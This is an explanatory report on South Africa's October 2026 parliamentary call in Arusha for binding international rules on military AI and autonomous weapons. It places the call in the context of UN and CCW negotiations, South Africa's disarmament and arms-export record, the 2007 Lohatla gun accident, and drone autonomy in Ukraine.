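# South Africa's October 2026 call for a treaty on military AI and autonomous weapons

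## What did South Africa call for in October 2026, and what do the terms mean?

On Monday 5 October 2026, a delegation of South African members of parliament called for a legally binding international instrument to govern the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Such an instrument is a treaty, or a protocol that adds rules to an existing treaty, and binds the states that join it. The delegation spoke in Arusha, Tanzania, on the first day of the 153rd Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. It also asked for safeguards to keep AI-enabled systems under "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners have argued over for more than a decade in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks had reached a late stage.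 In September an expert group in Geneva had agreed a text that could become the basis of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the states behind the group were to decide in November what came next.

The Parliament of South Africa published its account of the call three days later, in *South African (SA) Delegation Calls for Binding International Rules*. Doris Mpapane, a member of the African National Congress (ANC), made the call on a panel about what parliaments can do to uphold peace in a time of military AI. She said that AI technologies were advancing fast and that, without proper human oversight, they put civilians at serious risk. She also said current conflicts show that governance and accountability have to keep pace with the technology.

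Much of what she said concerned parliaments. She wanted members to learn more about the legal and ethical side of AI, and to use their oversight powers to scrutinise how armed forces buy, develop and deploy AI-enabled systems. Before the army buys targeting software, for example, a defence committee can ask what data the software uses, how often it errs and who can overrule it. Parliaments can start this work without a treaty or the agreement of other countries.

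Mpapane also wanted the rules to be written through a multilateral and inclusive process, because all countries, "regardless of their technological capacities, have a stake" in the result. Parliament did not report her reasons at length, but one is presumably that a country that builds no such weapons may still have them used on its territory. In *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (allAfrica, 2026), Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria noted that drones already shape conflicts in Africa and that foreign-made cluster munitions have done lasting harm to civilians there.

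Parliament did not name a forum for the negotiations, the systems that the instrument should ban, or a date. The words "legally binding" come from Parliament's summary of the delegation's position. In the sentences it quoted, Mpapane spoke more loosely of "norms, safeguards and governance frameworks". Members of the delegation also joined the Assembly's discussions on maritime security, where Mpapane talked about shipping lanes, undersea cables and the Strait of Hormuz.

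### Parliament and government

The people who spoke in Arusha were legislators, and the IPU is separate from the UN, where diplomats represent South Africa's government. Section 231 of the South African constitution makes the executive responsible for negotiating and signing treaties, and most treaties bind the country only after both houses of Parliament have approved them. The delegates could therefore urge a treaty, and their colleagues in Parliament might one day vote on one, but they could not open talks for South Africa.

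However, the call can't be dismissed as one party's view, because Parliament sends multi-party delegations to the IPU. Parliament announced that its delegation to the previous Assembly, in Istanbul in April 2026, included Mpapane and other ANC members alongside members of the Democratic Alliance, the uMkhonto weSizwe Party and the Economic Freedom Fighters. In the same notice, Parliament described the IPU as a place to put forward the country's "national perspectives".

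The government had raised AI two weeks before Arusha, in broader and softer terms. Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the UN in New York, gave an interview to the state news agency SAnews at the start of the General Assembly's 81st session. In *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, Molobela (2026) reported on 22 September that Nkosi said AI could have "a devastating impact" without guardrails and without a framework to guide its operation, development and spread. He added that technology companies had asked for slower development because of uncontrolled models and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems". He wanted the session to produce a statement committing the international community to develop a framework for global AI governance.

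Nkosi listed AI as one of several subjects South Africa would raise, alongside international peace and security, climate change, UN reform and inequality. He linked AI to the gap between rich and poor countries and was not talking about weapons in particular. A statement that commits states to work on a framework is also much weaker than a treaty. His remarks are in line with the Arusha call, but the interview is poor evidence that the government had adopted the delegation's demand.

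A year earlier, on 23 October 2025, South Africa made a statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. It said the expert group's draft was a good basis for moving towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but did not ask for a treaty on every military use of AI.

### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and drones

Three kinds of technology often run together in news reports, and a treaty could treat each of them differently.

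An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN papers often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Israeli Harpy is an old example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar and explodes. People decide whether to launch the Harpy and where to send it, but they don't choose the particular radar it attacks.

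A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, combines satellite images with data from other sensors and marks possible targets on a map. Officers then choose whether to strike, and the software does not release weapons itself. But the officers may have little real say in the decision if they have only a few seconds for each suggestion and no way to check it.

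With a remotely piloted drone, a person selects targets and fires from a distance. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sits at a ground station, flies the aircraft over a satellite link, watches its video and launches its missiles. Having nobody on board does not make the aircraft an autonomous weapon. Campaigners treat armed drones as a separate subject. For example, Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026) went to the First Committee on 15 October, ten days after the Arusha call.

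These cases differ in who selects the target, and a software update can change that. Suppose a soldier is steering a small drone by video towards a truck when the radio link fails. If the drone's software keeps tracking the truck the soldier chose, a person has still selected the target. If the software instead searches the road for any vehicle that looks military and attacks the first one it finds, the same drone has become an autonomous weapon. An inspector might see no difference between the two versions on the ground.

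### The scope of the call

Parliament described the call as one for rules on the "military use" of AI. The newspaper The Citizen reported it on 9 October in Patel's *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons* (2026). That headline is broader because it adds "autonomous weapons", a term that does not appear in Parliament's account of the call.

The addition matters because the two subjects only partly overlap. Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, and much of that has no direct link to a weapon, such as translating intercepted messages, predicting when an engine will fail, or planning convoys. A treaty on the military use of AI would cover all of this unless it included exceptions. It could also miss some autonomous weapons. The Harpy compares the signals it receives with a stored list of radar types, which takes very little that anyone would now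 call AI. A treaty limited to systems that use AI might therefore not cover the Harpy, while a treaty on machines that select and attack targets by themselves would.

The UN also treats the two subjects separately. A draft resolution on autonomous weapons, submitted to the First Committee in 2025, calls for "complementarity" between the discussion of AI and autonomy in the military domain and the one on lethal autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and also refers to autonomous weapons as a related but distinct discussion. The expert group in Geneva has a mandate for autonomous weapons only. Read literally, the Arusha delegation's request therefore goes beyond what the most advanced negotiating text could provide, even if every state accepted that text.

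It may not have been meant quite so literally. "Meaningful human control" is a term from the autonomous weapons debate, and a 2024 IPU resolution had already joined the two subjects in its title, much as The Citizen did. The delegation may well have had mainly autonomous weapons in mind. Still, the panel was about military AI in general, and Parliament's wording is closer to the speakers than a newspaper headline is. The safest reading is that the delegation wanted binding rules on military AI as a whole, with human control as the main safeguard, and left open whether one treaty or several should contain them.

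### Meaningful human control

No treaty defines the term. It commonly means that the people behind a use of force must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will treat as a target. They must also direct it, either by choosing the target or by setting the type of target, the area and the time within which it may attack, and they must be able to stop it.

Governments differ on how much of each they would require. For example, a commander might send a radar-hunting munition over open sea for one hour, set to attack a single type of warship radar. The commander knows roughly what is out there and can be fairly sure what the munition will hit. If the same munition circles over a city for a day, the commander knows much less, because a radar may move next to a hospital or civilians may gather around it. A government that insists on human approval of every strike would object to both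 missions. One that accepts limits fixed in advance would probably allow the first and have doubts about the second.

This is a large part of what the expert group has been arguing about. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, described a session on 2–6 March 2026 where delegations worked through the draft and pressed for strong international rules to uphold human control. There is wide agreement that control matters, but not on what a soldier must do, see or know to have it.

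The delegation in Arusha applied the phrase more broadly, to "AI-enabled systems". For a decision-support system, control would have to mean that the officer has enough time and information to reject a suggestion, and some real freedom to do so. The standard means hardly anything for a program that forecasts demand for spare parts, because the program doesn't direct force at anyone. It makes most sense for systems that help to find, choose or strike targets. Parliament did not report which AI-enabled systems the delegation would apply it to.

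### Resolutions, treaties and the bodies that adopt them

A resolution records what a body wants, while a treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. The 2025 draft resolution on autonomous weapons is a typical resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign coalition, it calls on states to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument". A government that ignores this request breaks no law, though it may face political consequences. It would violate international law if it ratified a treaty and then fielded a weapon the treaty bans. Because a treaty binds only its members, one without the main military powers would place no legal limits on their arsenals.

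Four bodies come up again and again in this debate, and they have very different powers.

The IPU can adopt resolutions, which are addressed primarily to parliaments, but it cannot make a treaty or instruct a government. Its Standing Committee on Peace and International Security, which met on military AI in Arusha, is responsible for shaping parliamentary responses to questions of peace and security. The British group of the IPU (BGIPU) described an Assembly programme with a wide range of panels and workshops, on subjects including military AI, mental health, mountain ecosystems and the future of work. According to the IPU, members were to vote on resolutions about the rights of people with disabilities and, as an emergency item, climate-related disasters in the Himalayan region, so there was no resolution on military AI to which South Africa's call could be attached. A new subject can be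 put to an immediate vote through the emergency procedure, but a request needs two thirds of the votes cast, and the Assembly can take up only one.

The IPU had, however, taken a position on autonomous weapons two and a half years earlier. On 27 March 2024, at its 148th Assembly in Geneva, members of parliament from more than 140 countries adopted *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (IPU, 2024), a resolution that also covers artificial intelligence. It starts from the view that rules on autonomy in weapons need "a holistic understanding" of what that autonomy does, and that people who decide on and control the use of such weapons must weigh the ethical and legal issues. The IPU (2024) warned that weapons that select targets independently of human control make it harder to hold anyone legally accountable and make war crimes more likely, that they could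 set off arms races and pre-emptive strikes, and that armed groups might acquire them. Among other things, the resolution urges parliaments to discuss these threats with a wide range of outside bodies.

South Africans took part in that work. Sylvia Lucas, who led the delegation, spoke about autonomous weapons and AI at the Forum of Women Parliamentarians on 23 March, and the next day Doris Dlakude presented amendments to the draft resolution on behalf of the South African Parliament (Parliament of South Africa, 2024). The IPU has since dealt with AI mainly as a matter of democracy and rights, as in *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (IPU, 2026), a motion that its Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted in Istanbul in April 2026.

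Every UN member state has a vote in the First Committee. The General Assembly decides which items the committee handles, and in 2025 it allocated nineteen (UN General Assembly, *Report of the First Committee*, 2025). The committee holds a general debate, then discusses the items by theme, and finally votes on draft resolutions, which go to the full Assembly. It also hears from organisations that have no vote. For example, Laurent Gisel addressed the committee on 14 October for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee*, 2026). A majority is enough to pass a resolution. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Such a resolution is not binding, but the Assembly can also vote to convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

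The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is an arms treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon or its remains, such as blinding lasers or landmines. Its parties can add a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons, which would bind each state that consents to it. They decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes without a vote if no state objects, so one government can block a text that all the others support. This protects states from rules they reject, but it also lets the most reluctant states control the pace.

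The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts is subordinate to the meetings of the convention's parties. Despite its name, it consists of state delegations, and its job is to draft. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that he revised after each round of comments. States outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups can take part as observers but have no say in the decisions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which the chair took observers through his latest changes. In 2023 the parties mandated the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or in a political declaration. The group can recommend a text, but it cannot adopt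 a protocol or decide by itself to start negotiating one.

The group had finished its work by the time the delegation spoke in Arusha. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed a text (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). The First Committee began its annual work in New York the following month. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) counted the Geneva and New York meetings among the season's main disarmament events. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had suggested that governments use the First Committee to declare their support for negotiations and their intention to begin them urgently, then agree a mandate to negotiate a protocol at the CCW's Review Conference in November.

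Only a decision of the second kind would have started treaty talks inside the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no vote at the conference, sent a video message when it opened on 16 November. He urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). The delegates agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

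## How does the call fit South Africa's record and Africa's interests?

The Arusha call went further than South Africa's diplomats had in the First Committee a year earlier. On 23 October 2025, South Africa (2025) backed the rolling text as a step towards a binding instrument and noted that it was a party to the CCW and all five of its protocols. It did not want to "rush through the process", but warned that technology was advancing so quickly that states risked being permanently behind.

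The statement described the expert group's mandate as preparation for a treaty, although CCW members had left open whether it would lead to one. The government therefore did want a treaty on autonomous weapons and was content to work for one in the CCW, where any member could block it.

The delegation's demand was wider because it covered all military use of AI, which the government had hardly addressed before. In the committee's general debate on 8 October 2025, South Africa (2025) mentioned AI in passing. It hoped that states would approach AI as cooperatively as they had approached cyber security, on which they had just agreed to set up a permanent UN forum. In the same speech it asked for a treaty against an arms race in outer space "without delay", but it did not ask for one on military AI. On 23 October its diplomats spoke of human rights and humanitarian law, and of the ethical and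 moral questions that autonomous weapons raise, but they did not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

The two positions are closer on urgency. Both the delegation and the government worried that rules were lagging behind technology, and neither set a deadline. The remark about not rushing came when the expert group still had a year of drafting left. By the time Mpapane spoke in Arusha, the group had agreed its text, so a call for patience would no longer have meant giving it time to draft.

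South Africa's absence from the sponsors of a draft resolution is one sign that its government was not leading the push for a treaty that autumn. In October 2026 the First Committee approved the draft, L.37, which called on CCW members to negotiate further rules on autonomous weapons. According to Hassen's analysis in allAfrica, the three African co-sponsors were Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Not sponsoring a resolution doesn't mean opposing it, but sponsorship takes little effort and would have been an easy way for the government to show that it had adopted the Arusha demand as its own.

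### The disarmament record

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Technicians took the bombs apart over the next year or so, and in July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account.

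Ministers still cite this history. In *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament*, the foreign minister, Lamola (2026), told diplomats in Geneva in February 2026 that dismantling the country's nuclear weapons had been right both morally and strategically. He asked why other states insisted they needed such weapons if South Africa could give up its own despite an uncertain future.

South Africa's nuclear disarmament was an unusual case. The apartheid government decided to give up its bombs as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat that had justified them was fading. Some historians also suspect that de Klerk did not want an ANC-led government to inherit them. A country that thinks it needs autonomous weapons for a war it is fighting now is in a very different position. The episode still gives South African diplomats an answer to the charge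 that they only ask others to disarm.

South Africa's part in the ban on anti-personnel landmines is perhaps more relevant here. The country had made and used these mines. In 1997 it gave them up and destroyed its stockpile, and its ambassador Jackie Selebi chaired the Oslo conference that agreed the treaty. South Africa had also produced cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It signed the ban on them in 2008 but did not ratify it until 2015.

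South Africa held two disarmament presidencies in 2026. The first was of the Arms Trade Treaty's twelfth conference, which opened in Geneva on 24 August. The treaty requires members to assess, before exporting arms, whether the buyer might use them to violate humanitarian or human rights law, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. In *Keynote Address*, Lamola (2026) asked members to watch for transfers that would breach their obligations. He emphasised small arms, which he blamed for destabilising whole regions of Africa, and his prepared speech did not mention autonomous weapons or AI. The conference was an obvious occasion to promote a treaty on either, if South Africa had wanted to use its presidency that way.

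South Africa's second presidency was at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo chaired in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear explosions and tests, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration rejected nuclear deterrence and invited all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

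The conference can count as a success for its president, but consensus was easier because no nuclear-armed state belongs to the treaty. In the CCW, Mabhongo's colleagues have to negotiate with Russia and the United States. South Africa also has plenty of experience of trying to reach consensus with such states. Lamola complained in February that the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that also works by consensus, had been paralysed for more than thirty years.

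### Arms exports and drones

South Africa also sells weapons, and more of them than a few years ago. In 2025 the cabinet committee that licenses arms exports, the National Conventional Arms Control Committee (NCACC), approved 582 export permits to 42 countries. Daily Dispatch (2026) put their value at R10.1 billion, just under US$600 million and nearly three times the 2024 figure. Europe took 42% by value, the Middle East 23% and Africa 20%. The wider industry has more than 600 companies, according to Polity (2026), and its associations estimate that it exports to over 115 countries, more than 40 of them in Africa.

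Very little of this trade would fall under a treaty on autonomous weapons. Almost half of the 2025 total was ammunition, including a single R3.3 billion order of shells for Germany, and about a tenth was armoured vehicles. The only drone identified in Daily Dispatch's breakdown went to Colombia for R2.5 million, but the breakdown also lists several aircraft of unspecified type, including six for Iraq worth R802 million. It has no separate entry for loitering munitions such as the Harpy, and its broad "munitions" category could include some.

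The Milkor 380 is the drone that has drawn the most attention. Campbell (2026), in *Milkor promotes its 380 large drone for South African border surveillance*, called it the largest drone yet designed and built in Africa. It first flew in September 2023 and can stay in the air for long periods at medium altitude. Milkor offers it for surveillance, supporting troops in combat and long-range strikes. The company told Moyo (2026), in *SA-made Milkor combat drone deployed in Middle East*, that it had made its first deliveries and that the aircraft was operating in the Middle East. It would not disclose the customer, the number delivered, the country where the drones fly or whether any had seen combat.

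The Milkor 380 is not an autonomous weapon by that description, but it carries equipment that could support more autonomy. In September 2026 Milkor signed an agreement with the French firm Safran to explore fitting better cameras for surveillance and targeting, and navigation that keeps working when an enemy jams satellite signals. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can finish an attack without a radio link.

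Another South African company, Paramount, has marketed a product that comes closer to being an autonomous weapon. It unveiled the N-Raven, a small attack drone designed to fly in swarms, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2021. The company advertised the drone's autonomy, which can refer to flying in formation as well as to choosing targets. The N-Raven would be an autonomous weapon only if it chose its own targets.

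A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore cost South African industry little at present. That makes the government's support easy to believe but less impressive than giving up landmines the country already had. The broader instrument the delegation asked for could affect more of the industry. In 2025 South African firms exported R985 million of measuring and communications equipment and R460 million of observation and countermeasures equipment. Some of this may well use AI, or come to use it, and rules on all military AI would have to specify what sellers must check.

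A sharper test of South Africa's record is whether it controls its existing arms exports. The NCACC can refuse a permit if a weapon might reach someone else or be used for war crimes. The state set it up after apartheid, under which a secretive arms industry had supplied wars around the world. Currency's *South Africa arms regulator in trouble* argues that the NCACC has failed at this task, citing a 2021 Open Secrets investigation that found mortars, probably South African, at the site of an attack on civilians in Yemen. In *The great hypocrisy of South Africa's arms exports*, the Southern Africa Litigation Centre reviewed export records from 2022 to mid-2025 and found approved sales to countries under military rule or accused of war crimes. It says these sales appear to break South African and international law.

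The NCACC rejects much of this. It said that it had licensed nothing for countries under UN embargo, that it knew of no diversion to countries at war, and that claims of South African weapons in Gaza and Ukraine were wrong. How reliable these assurances are depends on how thoroughly it checked. The United Arab Emirates, for example, bought ten South African armoured vehicles and an aircraft in 2025, while facing repeated accusations, which it denies, of arming one side in Sudan. In its October 2025 speech in the general debate, South Africa urged other states to stop sending arms to the parties in Gaza because the parties might use them to break the laws of war, and its critics are asking it to apply the same standard to its own exports.

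In Arusha, Mpapane wanted legislators to scrutinise how armed forces buy and use AI. But when the value of export contracting permits rose from R5.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to R17 billion in the next, a committee of the same Parliament welcomed the rise as evidence of recovery in the industry, the Parliament of South Africa reported. A committee can properly want jobs and prompt decisions, but one that judges the regulator by the value of sales is less likely to ask what a buyer's targeting software does.

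### The Lohatla accident

Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes cite a South African accident as an early case of a robot killing soldiers. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. This type of gun can follow and fire at aircraft automatically when its crew connects it to a radar and computer. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame, and the story has circulated in that form ever since.

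The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave Parliament a more ordinary account four days later. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, and shortly afterwards it swung all the way to the left and fired along the line of guns. Lekota said the crews had set all eight guns to manual, a mode in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel so that it can't move sideways. In the other mode, a computer keeps the barrel within limits the crew sets in advance.

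A board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, reported in January 2008. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the board found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects how the crew moves it. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A similar pin had already failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board wanted the guns redesigned and tested again before the army accepted them back. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police had both ruled out software and human negligence.

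Not everyone accepted the second part. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the crew's safety stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, seemed to have been missing, and that this would amount to negligence. The public accounts also disagree about the burst. Lekota said 15 to 20 shells were fired in an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht put it at eight shells in two seconds. Lekota's figure can't be right, because each barrel fires only about nine rounds a second.

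The inquiry found that a mechanical part broke on a gun in manual mode. It did not find that a computer chose to fire at people, so Lohatla is a poor example of an autonomous weapon going wrong. The inquiry also did not show that automatic fire is safe in general, because the guns were not using it. Press reports of the findings explain how the barrel came free to turn but say much less about why the gun then fired.

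The failure to pass on a known defect is the part most relevant to autonomous weapons. Their buyers also depend on the seller to disclose problems, and those problems are harder to see than a sheared pin. Hassen recommends that African governments require suppliers to disclose how a weapon finds its targets and how it performed in tests, and that they reassess the weapon after any software change.

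### African positions and African wars

On paper, the Arusha call is closer to the African Union's position than to the South African government's own 2025 statement. In March 2025, the Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, discussed the misuse of AI in war and asked for a common African position and an African charter on AI. It has also called for rules on AI that follow humanitarian law and secure meaningful human control. In Freetown in 2024, representatives of the West African bloc ECOWAS agreed a communiqué specifically on autonomous weapons. They supported negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions but did not settle on a clear mandate for the talks. The African Group in Geneva has also asked for binding rules.

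African states do not all agree. Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained in October 2026 on L.37, which passed by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. Burundi's abstention was a move towards the majority, since it had voted against the proposal in December 2025. South Africa is well placed to work on these differences. Lamola said in August that the country had recently won a seat on the Peace and Security Council and was chairing the Southern African Development Community.

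Drones are killing large numbers of civilians in Africa now. In Sudan, the UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones between January and October 2026. A 2022 attack in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed at least 57. In Somalia, strikes with Turkish drones killed 23 civilians in 2024, 14 of them children. Hassen, who collected these figures, cautions that they do not show that any of the drones chose targets by themselves. The figures are evidence of who gets hurt when cheap aircraft make it easier to strike from a distance, but they provide little evidence of what autonomy would change.

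Her main argument compares autonomous weapons with foreign-made cluster munitions, whose unexploded bomblets Africans have had to live with. The manufacturer decides how often a bomblet fails and the user decides where to drop it, while the farmer who later finds it had no say in either decision. If autonomous weapons spread in the same way, Africa would again bear much of the harm from design choices made elsewhere, and a treaty is one of the few ways its governments can influence those choices.

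The comparison has limits. A bomblet can kill someone decades after a war, whereas an autonomous weapon is most dangerous while it is searching for targets. Harm from an autonomous weapon would also be harder to trace, because wreckage may not show whether a person or a program picked the target. African states could keep such weapons out of their own armies by joining a treaty, but it would not bind a foreign power that did not join and used them in Sudan or Somalia. South Africa doesn't fit neatly among the countries harmed by weapons made elsewhere, because it has made cluster munitions and still sells a fifth of its arms exports, by value, to other African countries.

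Cost might also make some African armies want to stay free to use autonomous weapons. Mali, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia have all bought Turkish Bayraktar drones in recent years, because these let a government attack insurgents over huge areas without paying for a fleet of fighter jets. A weapon that needs no trained pilot and no dependable radio link would cost even less to operate. Money is tight in South Africa's own armed forces. *Why South Africa's biggest drone isn't flying for the country* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that they had not bought a single Milkor 380 four years after signing a memorandum about it. An army that can't afford a large drone and its ground crews may be attracted to a small one that attacks without a pilot, particularly if its enemies already have drones.

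The United States and Russia voted against L.37, and most African states voted for it. That doesn't fit well with the objection, which some officers would no doubt also raise, that rich states built up their arsenals first and now want rules that keep others behind. The argument from cost is harder to dismiss, especially for weapons that attack military objects in unpopulated areas, such as a drone sent after an armed vehicle in the desert. It is weaker where insurgents live among civilians, as they do in much of the Sahel, because the difficult part there is telling them apart, and a cheaper weapon doesn't make that easier.

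## How are AI and autonomous weapons used in current wars?

Forces in Ukraine already choose between drones that need a pilot and drones that don't. Software also helps armed forces find and rank targets, most visibly in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Some reports still treat drones in general as autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) refers to autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", and then describes drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, though a person may well have picked the target in each attack.

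### The steps of a strike

An American headquarters looking for a truck that carries a missile launcher can use the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes how the system works. Satellites and drones send back far more pictures than people can look at, so computer-vision software searches them and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst then has to confirm that the object is a launcher and not a fuel tanker. Radar data and intercepted signals appear on the same screen, which makes this check quicker.

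Next, someone has to decide whether to attack this truck, and with what. The software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an officer picks one. Approval is supposed to be a separate decision, in which a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, weighs the value of the target against the risk to civilians. The order then goes out through the same program. The missile steers itself, as many have for decades, and analysts study new pictures to assess what it hit.

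Software does most of the work of finding and sorting targets and steering weapons, while people confirm and choose targets and approve strikes. But these people rely largely on the information on their screens. If an old database entry lists a school as a barracks, a missile can hit the school even when every later step goes as planned.

The operator of a small attack drone may go through the same steps alone in a few minutes. The operator sees a vehicle on video, decides that it belongs to the enemy and flies the drone into it. Automatic final guidance takes over only the steering at the end. An autonomous weapon also detects, identifies and chooses the target, so a person has to approve the attack before anyone knows exactly what the target will be.

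### Drones that finish an attack alone

All three kinds of drone appear in reports from Ukraine, but the evidence for them differs.

| Kind of drone | Who picks the target | If the radio link fails | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The pilot, on video | The pilot loses control | Confirmed on both sides |
| With automatic final guidance | The operator, who locks the drone on | The drone continues to that target | Confirmed on both sides |
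| Autonomous weapon | Software, after launch | The attack goes ahead | Very probable on the Russian side, from Ukrainian evidence |

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone. Even without jamming, that signal is often weakest in the last seconds of flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings.

The Russian Molniya can keep following a target after it loses its link to the operator. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, described it as a winged drone made of foam and plywood that at first cost about $300. Once the operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it, the onboard computer tracks the object by its contrast and movement and corrects the flight. The software doesn't classify what it follows, so only the operator judges whether the target is a tank or a tractor, and nobody can call the drone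 back after the link fails. All the mass-produced versions have this equipment. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

The Institute for the Study of War, another American research institute, says that final guidance and target locking are narrow tasks that need little computing power. This helps explain how such a cheap drone can do them.

Ukraine uses the same technique. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which drew on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian drones could recognise and lock on to a target from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. It also found that people still made the decisions to attack. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Breaking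 Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. The estimate doesn't show how many reached the front.

Manufacturers' claims need particular care. ZALA, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, has said that a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS the flight path looked as if a person had steered the drone to the end. In a typical Lancet attack, staff at a ground station choose the target from another drone's video.

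Some upgrades that sound like autonomous targeting only help a drone navigate. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported that these long-range drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This makes them harder to jam.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

Some older weapons indisputably select their own targets. The American navy's Phalanx gun, in service since around 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The new development is cheap drones that search for vehicles or buildings on land, where civilians live.

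In March 2025, CSIS wrote that such autonomy was not yet present in the war in Ukraine. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found that those from June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other communication link, but carried a powerful Nvidia computer that reportedly ran image-recognition software. The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone after launch. But a drone flying to a fixed point wouldn't need a modem either, so the evidence that the V2U picks its own targets depends on the software.

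Bondar also cited a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and then attacked. This was before the version without modems appeared, so an operator may have been involved.

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators initially directed the drone, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The Insider's summary of a New York Times report from August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) described the drone as guided "entirely" by AI, which seems too strong. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte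 angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

Their evidence is an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer they found, with unencrypted object-recognition code that they could still read, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). The computer is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The drone was apparently a Molniya, a type that normally needs an operator to lock it onto a target. If so, a better computer and different software were enough to turn it into an autonomous weapon.

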